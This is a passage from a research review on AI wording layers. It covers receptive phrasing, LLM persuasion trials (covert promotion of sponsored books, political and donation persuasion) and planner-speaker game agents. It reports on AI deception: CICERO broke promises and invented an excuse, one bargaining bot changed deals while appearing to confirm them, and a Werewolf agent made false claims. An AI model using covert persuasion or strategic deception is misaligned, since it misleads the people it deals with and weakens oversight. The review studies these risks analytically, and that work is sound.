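Isley and colleagues then showed 200 people pairs of replies, each an original and its receptive version. People rated the receptive versions of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also thought the person who had asked would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions, and said they would rather take their own problems to whoever wrote them. Even those who agreed that the asker was in the wrong preferred the receptive version. Replies written by language models gained only 0.13 points, probably because most of the originals were already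 receptive.

All of these are opinions, and some are guesses about how a stranger would react. Nobody measured whether the people who had asked for advice apologized or changed their behaviour. The experiment also didn't test whether readers of the softer version thought the person was less at fault. This would matter in a refusal letter, where "This loan may not be the right fit at the moment" is kinder than "We have refused your application" but could lead an applicant to think she only has to wait.

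Four common automatic measures of *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, rated the receptive versions as more sycophantic, even though those versions still told the person they were in the wrong. A bank that screened its letters with such a measure might reject considerate refusals in favor of curt ones.

The same researchers also tested whether a request for a different tone changes the decision itself. They gave models each conflict twice, once in the words of the person asking and once as a neutral account in the third person. Let *a* be the share of conflicts in which the model blamed the person less after reading their own words, and *b* the share in which it blamed them more. Isley and colleagues' score for deference is then

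½ + (a − b) / 2,

so a score of ½ means that telling the story oneself gives no advantage on average. The table converts their scores back to a − b, in percentage points.

| Model | Usual instructions | Asked to be receptive | Judges first, then rewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −6 | +12 | −4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −2 | +8 | 0 |

When the researchers asked for a more receptive tone, without mentioning the verdict, both models changed some of their verdicts, becoming more lenient towards the person asking. When the models first wrote their judgement and then reworded it, the added leniency almost disappeared, but the replies still became much more receptive.

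This is strong evidence that fixing the decision before anyone asks for a particular tone keeps the tone from affecting it, even when one model does both the deciding and the phrasing. That is one part of what designers want from the split.

### Weaker and stronger models

The experiments that measured people's choices mostly used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, which are well behind the models of late 2026. None of these experiments compared how readers responded when a weaker and a stronger model worded the same decision. Isley and colleagues' participants read replies by several recent models, but the results for readers combine those models. Marusich and colleagues had newer models write explanations from the same prompts. These explanations were similar enough to the originals that they expected similar results, but they didn't test them on people.

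Poelitz and colleagues compared three generations of models on the puzzle, but human judges saw only GPT-4.1's moves. When the models placed a piece, GPT-4.1 was right 53 percent of the time, GPT-5 58 percent and GPT-5.5 67 percent. Their uncertainty remained a poor guide to their mistakes. On a scale where 50 percent is guessing and 100 percent is perfect, it scored between 55 and 66 percent at separating each model's wrong moves from its right ones. All three also made many more mistakes when the board contained similar-looking pieces, but reported hardly any more uncertainty. Hedges based on the newer models' uncertainty would probably not have been placed much better than GPT-4.1's.

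Rathi and colleagues come closest to a comparison between weak and strong models. They calculated the risk that a reader relies on a confident answer that is wrong:

risk = P(reader relies | confident wording) × P(answer is wrong | confident wording).

In English, people relied on confident wording 66 percent of the time, and 11 percent of GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong, so the risk that a confident answer is both wrong and relied on is about 7 percent. The table shows the results for all three models.

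| Model | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 24% | 23% | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

The strongest model carries by far the lowest risk, but only because it makes fewer mistakes. The first factor in the formula, reliance, is the same for all three models because the researchers measured it only once per language. The calculation also combines people's reliance on geography answers with the models' error rates on exam questions, so the percentages are only rough estimates.

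When an answer can be right or wrong, a more accurate model makes it safer to believe a confident sentence. But whether to buy payment insurance at €18 a month often has no right answer. If confident wording leads more applicants to buy it, better accuracy won't reduce that effect.

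## Persuasion experiments and what drives their effects

A bank that earns money from payment insurance has a reason to tell its language model to promote that insurance. The rules would still determine the loan decision, and every figure in the letter could still be correct. Researchers have measured the effect of such instructions, usually by having a model steer people towards a purchase, a donation or a political opinion. In most of these trials, the model could use any fact it knew or make one up. A wording layer is not allowed to do either, so it matters whether the persuasion came from the facts or from how the model presented them.

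### Choosing a book with a chatbot

One shopping trial comes close to testing a wording layer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A randomly chosen fifth of the titles they saw were secretly sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. One group used an ordinary search page. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

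Afterwards, people said whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, towards which books. The last column of the table gives the average share of correct guesses, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote the sponsored book | 61.2% | 17.9% |
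| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote it without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Listing the sponsored book first had little effect, but the rate more than doubled when the model was told to promote the book. With the warning and labels, the rate was only 5.7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

The model had little control over which books people saw. It wrote the search query and could search again, but a separate program returned the five closest matches and then picked one at random to be sponsored, so no query could favour sponsored books. The model had instructions to show all five in the order it received them. Better writing in general would have helped all five books equally, so it can't explain the jump. The extra choices of sponsored books therefore came from how the model talked about the five books.

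People could also swap their book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, so people seemed to value the books the model had promoted as much as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each group whose chatbot had promoted a book. But choosing the wrong free book does little harm, whereas the insurance in the loan example costs €864.

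### Which sales tactics a fidelity check would stop

Salvi and colleagues classified the tactics in every description. The models used superlatives for nearly every sponsored book and made the other four books less attractive. They either added warnings, for example that some readers had found a book slow, or gave a book one flat line that read like a genre label. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

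The researchers then estimated how strongly each tactic was associated with choosing a sponsored book. Their estimate is how much sponsored choices would rise if a model used the tactic in every possible description on one side and in none on the other. Multiplying it by the actual difference in use gives a rough idea of how much each tactic contributed.

| Tactic | Difference in use | Estimated rise if complete | Rough contribution | Would a fidelity check stop it? |
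|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the other books | 55 points | 20.9 points | 11.5 points | Only if the catalogue doesn't support them |
| Thin descriptions of the other books | 42 points | 18.9 points | 7.9 points | No |
| Linking the sponsored book to the reader's tastes | 65 points | 11.8 points | 7.7 points | Not if the reader stated those tastes |
| Praise that the catalogue can't confirm | 43 points | 4.3 points | 1.8 points | Yes |
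| False praise | 3 points | −16.3 points | −0.5 points | Yes |

A check that rejected false and unconfirmed praise would stop tactics that account for about 1 of the 28 points in the table. If it also rejected every warning about a rival book, the total would rise to about 13. A strict check would probably fall between these figures, because some warnings are fair and the catalogue would support them.

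These estimates are associations rather than measured effects, because the models chose their own tactics and a reader who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted warmer descriptions of it. The estimates for both kinds of praise are too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Superlatives are missing from the table because nearly every sponsored description had them, which left too little variation to measure their effect. A check for additions would stop superlatives such as "an absolute masterpiece", and that could matter more than these figures suggest.

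A length rule might catch thin descriptions, which a fidelity check would miss. The prompt that told models to avoid notice also asked for descriptions of similar length. Under this prompt, the difference in length fell from 67 words to 29, the difference in thin descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, and the share of choices that went to sponsored books fell from 61 to 41 percent. The models also used fewer warnings and personal appeals, so the drop in sponsored choices can't be attributed entirely to the length rule. People still chose sponsored books twice as often as chance would predict.

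A simpler protection is to remove the "sponsored" field from the data the model receives, so that it can't identify which book to favour. This works less well for a bank with one product to sell, because a capable model could infer that the bank wants applicants to buy the insurance even if the record doesn't mention the bank's commission.

### Persuading with facts

Experiments on political persuasion give the best evidence on whether facts or presentation persuade people. In the largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who'd had no persuasive conversation.

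Each model received one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, to appeal to the person's moral values or to provide facts and evidence. The basic instruction, just to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinions by 8.3 points. The instruction to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, the most of any. The instruction to appeal to moral values moved them less than the basic one.

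The *information density* of a message or conversation is the number of checkable claims it contains. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between all the versions tested, and for 75 percent among models with their developers' own training.

The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. Telling a model to invent information made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by AISI, the British government institute that took part in the research, suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and start using weaker ones. If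 so, a fidelity check would limit persuasion mainly by leaving the model with fewer claims to make.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that conversations were more persuasive than a single 200-word message, by 41 percent with GPT-4o and 52 percent with GPT-4.5. A bank that replaces its letters with a chatbot should therefore expect the wording to have more influence, even if its decision rules stay the same.

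### Slowing an AI down to human speed

If persuasion depends on the number of claims, an AI should lose much of its advantage when it has to write as slowly and briefly as a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in trials with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the political issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When the AI still did better, 43 of them returned for coaching. They practised against the AI and could look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. In the same round, the researchers added a version of the AI limited to human length and speed.

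| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with the unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI with human limits | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unlimited AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The limited AI and the coached debaters tied. The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, while their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell only about half as much.

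Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the differences in persuasiveness, and it was a better predictor than the number of words. The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, so confident wording, which makes readers overlook errors, doesn't explain why the AI was more persuasive.

But the limits reduced length, speed and the number of claims together, so the trial can't show which of them mattered. The number of claims alone also doesn't explain how persuasive the debaters were. Coaching raised their claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a total of roughly five. The debaters made less than half as many claims as the limited AI but were just as persuasive, so they must have been doing something else well.

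The limited AI made about a third as many claims as it did without limits, but its effect on opinions fell by only about 30 percent, from about 14 points to nearly 10.

The same researchers measured donations of real money. They gave each person a £1 bonus to keep or donate to Save the Children. They compared an AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

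When the researchers asked again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points among those who answered. This fading does little to protect someone reading a bank's offer, because she may sign it the same day.

### When asking for facts backfires

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave newer models the same instruction to use facts and got mixed results. In two experiments with 19,145 people, chatbots argued about a $15 minimum wage and about whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees reserved for a state's residents. The table shows how many percentage points each model in the second experiment added to the share of people who agreed with its position.

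| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The gains for Claude and Grok are small compared with their uncertainty. The loss for GPT-5 is more convincing, because GPT-4.1 had lost about 4 points in the first experiment. Averaged over all the models, the instruction made no clear difference.

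Chen and colleagues then had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Prominent use of sources and numbers was not associated with how far people changed their minds. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone phone their state representative, had the strongest association. Hedging and arguing directly against the person were associated with smaller changes. These are associations too, and a chatbot is probably more likely to suggest phoning a politician to someone it has already persuaded.

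The two groups also measured different things. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims, while Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the sources and figures were. A reply can contain many checkable claims without naming a source, so sources may add little even if the number of claims matters a lot. Chen and colleagues do show that the instruction itself isn't a reliable way to make every model more persuasive.

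Their result for calls to action matters more for the loan letter, because a call to action needs no new facts. "To add your cover, just tick the box" would pass a fidelity check if the form has such a box.

### Trials in which AI had no advantage

Some research suggests that language models aren't especially persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models directly with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was g = 0.02 (Cohen's d corrected for small samples), so models and humans were almost equally persuasive on average.

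The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In four of the seven studies, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. The average was nearly zero, but results varied widely from study to study. The later trials against debaters and canvassers are better evidence about recent models in conversation.

A model that is only as persuasive as people can still have influence, depending on what it replaces. An equally skilled model changes little at a bank that already employs a good copywriter to sell insurance, but if the bank had been sending a plain form letter, the model exposes its customers to skilled persuasion for the first time.

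*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. Participants had a chance of winning £97 and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. On average, those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 gave £25.80, those who discussed it with another participant gave £28.30, and those who discussed it with nobody gave £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant.

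The chatbot wrote about eight times as much as the human advisers and more often gave facts about the charity. People found its advice far more convincing, but it didn't raise donations, probably because nobody had told the chatbot to raise them. When the researchers asked the model directly how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, though, the amounts it suggested averaged £37, about the same as the human advisers'. It endorsed what the person was planning to do 87 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the human advisers.

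In the Save the Children trial, by contrast, a model told to raise money clearly did so. The charities, models and sums differed, but the comparison suggests that a model's goal matters more than how many facts it offers. Maier and colleagues had only about 140 people in each group, so they could have missed a difference of a few pounds. Their averages would also hide the effect of an adviser that made generous people more generous and cautious people more cautious.

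### Whether more capable models are more persuasive

In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of very different sizes the same conversational training, so that only size and the original training differed. Larger models were more persuasive. Across all the models tested, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training raised persuasion by about 1.6 points.

Among models with their developers' own training, size no longer reliably predicted persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the overall trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. Chen and colleagues found Grok 4 the least persuasive of their newer models, although it had scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on a test of expert knowledge. In the shopping trial, the differences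 between the five models were too small to rule out chance.

A developer can also train for persuasion directly. Hackenburg and colleagues built a model that predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and code sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a small open model with 8 billion parameters as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A bank could similarly train a model on past sales and send whichever accurate letter the model predicts will sell the most insurance.

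The method added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for models with their developers' own training. Hackenburg and colleagues think the latter may write such similar replies that choosing among them makes less difference. If they are right, a bank can weaken this kind of optimisation by limiting how freely its system words letters, since selecting from 12 nearly identical letters would have little effect. For the open models, the method also chose replies with more claims, and a rule against adding facts would block that part of the gain.

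These results don't support the idea that persuasiveness simply rises with general capability, though the trials didn't include the strongest models of late 2026. The most persuasive systems may be those that developers rewarded for changing minds, whatever their scores on other tests.

### Tailoring the text to the reader

In the invented example with two types of reader, a model that recognised each reader's type sold 20 more policies per hundred people. Real gains from tailoring have so far been much smaller. In the 2025 political trials, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's opinion and reasons, and in some versions also facts such as age and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

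That figure measures only the effect of the extra information. Every model in those trials could respond to what the person typed, so even the ordinary versions tailored their arguments to some degree. Tailoring may also help more with products than with political arguments, because people want such different things from a book. In the shopping trial, linking the sponsored book to a reader's stated tastes was the only form of praise clearly associated with people choosing sponsored books more often.

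In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested tailoring arguments to signals that people can't easily hide. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with GPT-4 Turbo about everyday topics. In half of the conversations, the model received data on their heart rate and pupil size. Before people knew about the data, they rated the model 1.4 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had them. Across all conversations, including those held after the researchers told people about the data, the model moved opinions about 0.6 points further when it had them.

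Information density probably doesn't explain this result. Both versions had to keep their arguments to two sentences, and their replies were about equally long, though the version with the data asked fewer questions. But only that version also had an instruction to work out the person's state and choose a suitable tone, so some of the effect could come from the instruction. In a preliminary test, judges noticed the model adapting to emotions in only 15 percent of comparisons when it had the instruction alone, and in nearly all when it also had the data.

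The size of the effect is very uncertain because the experiment used so few people and such an old model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model needs more facts to become more persuasive. A wording layer that receives only the decision record gets no data like heart rate. A chatbot that delivers the same decision also has access to the applicant's questions, her spelling and how quickly she answers, unless its designers withhold them.

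### Models that persuade without instructions

A bank may not avoid these problems just by never telling its model to sell. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined how often models use persuasive techniques without being asked. Five models answered simulated users' questions about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained. The researchers took the questions from Reddit, so they could compare the models' answers with the most popular human replies.

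Of 7,657 replies by the models, 7,654 contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63 percent of human replies. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the techniques include encouraging someone and giving a logical reason, and a reply without either would often be useless.

The figures for framing are more worrying, because framing appeared in 34 percent of the models' replies and only about 5 percent of the human ones. GPT-5 used it most. But a long reply has more room for any technique than a short comment does. The audit also used simulated users, so it couldn't measure whether the framing changed anyone's mind.

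It is somewhat reassuring that Maier and colleagues' chatbot gave plenty of facts and reasons without changing average donations. Persuasive techniques used without a goal may move different readers in different directions, so that the effects cancel out. A letter about payment insurance is less likely to be neutral in this way, because it offers only one product and much of the writing about insurance that models learn from is meant to sell it.

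### What a model can do with a fixed set of facts

If the wording layer isn't allowed to add anything to the decision record, it can't make 37 claims about a loan with seven lines of data. This restriction removes the best-supported source of AI's advantage over human persuaders. It would also exclude the larger supply of relevant facts that makes up much of what a more capable model could otherwise contribute.

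But each additional claim seems to add less persuasion than the one before. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 results fit a logarithmic scale, on which going from 2 claims to 6 has the same effect as going from 12 to 36. If the same holds for letters, the first few facts have the most influence, and even a short letter contains those. A model that gives three reasons to buy the insurance and one reason not to could therefore have a considerable effect without adding anything.

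A model can also turn one fact into several claims, for example by stating the price of the insurance per day, per month, per year and over the whole loan in the same letter. Using a fixed format for the price limits both the number of claims and their framing.

A longer decision record can make the problem worse. Suppose the bank adds thirty true facts about illness, unemployment and past insurance claims. A model that is free to choose among them has enough material for a sales pitch. The bank can avoid this by marking which facts a letter must contain, giving equal space to the cases for buying and declining the insurance, and keeping everything else out of the model's prompt. The shopping trial suggests that equal space matters, because thin descriptions of rival books were among the tactics most closely associated with shoppers choosing sponsored books.

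None of these trials held the facts constant while changing the model's goal, so nobody knows how much persuasion would remain if the facts were the same. A bank could test this by giving two copies of a model the same record and requiring both letters to make the same claims. It would tell one copy to inform applicants and the other to sell them the insurance, then send each version to a random half of its approved applicants. If applicants who got the sales version still bought more policies, the difference would come entirely from order, emphasis and tone.

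## Game-playing systems with a separate planner and speaker

In the persuasion trials, one model both pursued the goal and wrote the text. Programs for bargaining and board games have often split these jobs between a planner, which chooses the offers or moves, and a language model, which talks to the other players. The games also leave a record of every move, so anyone can compare what a program wrote with what it did next.

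### Why researchers split bargaining programs in two

Around 2017, researchers trained single neural networks to bargain in English. They first trained a network to imitate human conversations, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network towards whatever earns a reward, to improve the deals it made. Because the same parameters controlled both the bargaining and the English, rewarding good deals ruined the English.

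*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes negotiations over second-hand goods from the website Craigslist. A network rewarded for good prices opened almost every conversation with "i can pick it up", and three sentences made up 82 percent of everything it wrote.

Their alternative has three parts. Suppose a buyer writes that $275 is a little high for a ten-year-old television and asks, "How about 150?"

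1. The *parser*, a short list of pattern-matching rules, reduces the message to a coarse act, propose(price=150).
2. The *manager*, a neural network that sees the earlier acts and the item's details, chooses the next act, such as counter(price=245).
3. The *generator* looks through human conversations for a reply of the same kind in a similar context, such as "How about [price]?", and fills in the price.

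Reinforcement learning now changes only the manager, so it can't make the sentences worse. In one version, the manager picks the kind of act and hand-written rules set the price, which for a counteroffer always splits the difference.

He et al. had online workers bargain with each program and rate how human it seemed. In the table, a price score of 1 means the program got its own target price, and 0 means it got the midpoint between the two sides' targets.

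| Bargainer | Human-likeness (1–5) | Price score | Talks ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, imitating people | 3.0 | −0.32 | 75% |
| Split system, imitating people | 3.3 | 0.06 | 84% |
| Split system with price rules | 3.6 | 0.23 | 75% |
| Single network, rewarded for price | 1.7 | 1.00 | 31% |
| Split system, rewarded for price | 2.8 | 1.00 | 22% |
| Person | 4.3 | −0.07 | 91% |

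Separating the planner from the speaker kept the language tolerable under reinforcement learning, but it didn't make the strategy sensible. Both programs rewarded for price did not compromise, and most people left without a deal. A simple rule for compromising worked much better.

The coarse act also can't capture a message's full meaning, as He and colleagues acknowledge. If a buyer asks whether the television has scratches, the manager may choose "inform", which means answering the question but doesn't specify the answer. The generator takes its reply from a conversation about some other item, so it could describe scratches that don't exist or fail to mention ones that do. The generator also supplies the arguments for a price. The human conversations it draws on include offers of free delivery, praise for the goods and mention of a buyer's very sick mother. A planner that sets only the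 price leaves nearly all the persuasion to the generator.

*Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2018) describes a program that learns its dialogue acts instead of using hand-written ones. It plays a game in which two players divide books, hats and balls that each values differently. The program sorts messages into 50 codes according to what tends to happen next in the conversation, so different ways of proposing the same deal tend to get the same code. To plan, it takes several codes, writes a message for each, simulates the rest of the conversation and sends the message with the best expected result.

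This program averaged 7.45 points against people, compared with 6.99 for a single network that also planned ahead and 6.64 for human players. People rated its language slightly above the single network's and below human language.

Planning also led some programs to change a deal while appearing to confirm it, for instance by answering an offer of two hats with "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". Yarats and Lewis found this trick only in programs that planned ahead. It worked against the models used as opponents, and scoring messages by their results does not penalize it.

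### How CICERO chose its moves and messages

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of a map of Europe. Before each turn they negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone submits orders at the same time. Players can rarely advance without another player's support, but promises are not binding.

In 2022, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, presented CICERO, a program built at Meta that plays the game in ordinary English. It chooses a message as follows:

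1. A model predicts every player's orders from the board and the conversations so far.
2. A planner refines these predictions and picks one set of orders for CICERO.
3. The planner also picks the orders it would like the recipient of the message to give. It considers only orders that this player might plausibly choose, and takes the ones that help CICERO most.
4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes candidate messages based on both sets of orders, which the researchers call *intents*.
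5. Filters remove bad candidates.

CICERO recalculates its intents every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest orders.

The intents serve as a record of CICERO's decisions. In a test on 126 game situations, expert players judged 93 percent of CICERO's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76 percent for a language model given only the conversation. One filter then flags messages that make the planned orders seem less likely. In a test with only 20 mismatches, it caught 65 percent of them.

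The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes another filter, which selects messages by their likely influence on the recipient. It estimates how the recipient would react to each of eight candidate messages and calculates how well CICERO's planned orders would then turn out. If the results differ enough, it drops the three worst messages. CICERO's orders stay the same throughout, so the filter estimates the effect of the wording alone.

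CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league against 82 people, who didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. It averaged 25.8 percent of the points in a game, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game.

### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They based its messages on the orders it intended to give. They labeled the training messages with intents using a model trained without the 5 percent of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied. According to *We need to talk about Cicero*, a member of the team implied in a tweet that the program could not deliberately deceive.

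*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) reviewed CICERO's game records and called it "an expert liar". Playing as France, CICERO agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, then suggested to Germany that they attack England. Playing as Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. In another game, it was offline for ten minutes, and when a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

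The invented girlfriend is an ordinary fidelity error, because nothing in the intents supported the claim. The filter for mismatched orders couldn't catch the claim because it wasn't about orders. The designers had also blocked about 100 words and phrases to prevent this kind of invention, but the list didn't stop this one.

The broken agreements are harder to classify, because a message can be true when CICERO sends it and false a minute later. For example, CICERO might tell England that it will support an English fleet, and plan to do so. Germany then offers a better deal, the planner recalculates, and CICERO attacks the fleet. The language model described the plan correctly and the planner chose the best move it could find, but England acted on a message that was no longer true.

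The planner does take earlier conversations into account, but only weakly. It chooses the orders *a* that maximize

u(a) + λ log τ(a),

where u(a) is CICERO's expected share of the final score, τ(a) is the estimated probability that a human would give those orders after the same conversations, and λ is 0.003. Suppose a human who had made a certain promise would keep it 90 percent of the time and carry out one particular betrayal 1 percent of the time. (These percentages are invented.) The betrayal then costs CICERO 0.003 × ln(0.90/0.01), or about 0.0135. It will break the promise for any larger gain, and 0.0135 is only about a tenth of an average player's score.

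CICERO's promises about later turns were even less connected to its planner, which decided only the current turn. A model that imitates human players filled in the intents for later turns, so when CICERO wrote about the next game year, it was describing what a person might do in its position.

Park and colleagues give one example that they say a change of plan can't explain. CICERO, again playing as France, first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. The order of the messages supports their reading, although the messages alone don't show which intents CICERO had when it wrote to England.

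The third step of CICERO's procedure may explain this. If CICERO is going to attack, it benefits most from England giving orders that leave the North Sea exposed. The planner would pass those orders to the language model, which would write a message encouraging England to give them. The system could therefore deceive England without any part of it containing an instruction to deceive.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, instead blame the filter that estimates how recipients will react. It tends to remove messages that would reveal an attack and leave the friendly ones. The designers meant the filter to stop CICERO from giving away its plans, and it can't write a false sentence itself. But a player who receives only the friendly messages can still get a false impression.

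The two sides also use different standards. Meta's researchers mainly checked whether a message matched CICERO's plan at the time of writing. Park and colleagues count any system as deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not it has intentions. CICERO could do fairly well by the first standard and badly by the second.

A bank's system can mislead people in the same way. Suppose its chatbot correctly tells an applicant on Monday that her rate will be 6.9 percent. On Wednesday the system raises the rate because of a new credit report, but she has already turned down another lender. A check of Monday's message against Monday's record finds no mistake. To prevent this, code would have to track what the chatbot has told each applicant, compare it with every new decision, and either send a correction or honor the earlier offer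 when the two differ.

### How much the conversation helped CICERO win

CICERO's league results don't show whether it won by negotiating well or by choosing good moves. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues tried to separate the two in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024). They first had copies of CICERO play 180 games against each other. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages, which were either normal, limited to game moves, or taken at random from old games.

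The messages had almost no effect on how many of the map's 34 supply centers a copy won. Messages limited to game moves helped most, but they gained a copy only 0.2 more centers than random messages did, and this could easily have been chance. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia gained a copy 2.8 centers. But these were copies of one program talking to each other, and people might react very differently to a player who sends them random messages.

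The researchers then ran 24 games with people who knew that some of their opponents were programs. CICERO won 20. Players recorded their planned moves before negotiating, so the researchers could count a persuasion attempt as successful if the recipient switched to the suggested move.

| Sender and recipient | Successful attempts at persuasion | Messages that broke a commitment | Messages the recipient took for lies |
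|---|---|---|---|
| CICERO to a person | 10.9% | 0.8% | 14.4% |
| Person to a person | 21.1% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Person to CICERO | 8.6% | 1.2% | – |

CICERO was about half as persuasive as people were with each other, so its victories probably owed much more to its planner than to its messages. It broke fewer commitments than the humans did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often. They may have distrusted it because it was a program, since by the end of a game they could usually tell which players were CICERO.

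The figures for broken commitments are rough. About half of the cases that the automatic detector flagged were false alarms. It checked only for specific moves that a player promised and didn't make, so it couldn't detect the betrayal of a general alliance, the kind Park and colleagues describe. CICERO may therefore have kept its promises about individual moves more reliably than people did and still have betrayed its allies.

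### Bargaining and game-playing systems since 2025

Newer systems still separate planning from speaking, but a language model now often does both. *AgreeMate*, a bargaining program from 2024, built on He and colleagues' design and used one language model as both manager and generator. In *FishBargain* (2025), which helps people sell second-hand goods online, a language model first picks the bargaining act, then words the reply using randomly chosen "language skills", such as humor, complaints or praise for the product. Because the skills are chosen at random, a seller could use the records to measure how much each one affects the price.

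*PieArena* (2026) moves some of the persuasion into the plan. Its private planning module has instructions to offer "brief, selective rationale" when this makes the negotiator more credible or gets it a better deal. The planner therefore chooses which reasons the other side hears, whereas the bank in the loan example leaves that choice to the model writing the letter.

Researchers also use the split in Werewolf, a party game in which a few players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them through discussion. In *MultiMind* (2025), a planner decides what to communicate and a language model turns this into a speech. Starace and colleagues describe another agent that sorts possible statements into strategies, learns how often to use each one, and uses a language model trained to put the chosen strategy into words. When it plays a werewolf, it makes false claims about its role.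 The planner selects these false claims, so the text can match the decision record exactly and still be false.

A single model that both plans and speaks can still break its promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each language model negotiated and chose its own moves. According to another model's comparison of their promises with their orders, the promises they broke most often were to support another player or join an attack.

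*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the split between planner and speaker to test other negotiators. A fixed program plays the opponent and chooses both its price and the tone of its message, but the tone never changes the price. The tone reflects the opponent's real attitude in only some versions, so the researchers can see whether a negotiator is reading useful signals or merely reacting to the wording. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how well they used these signals.

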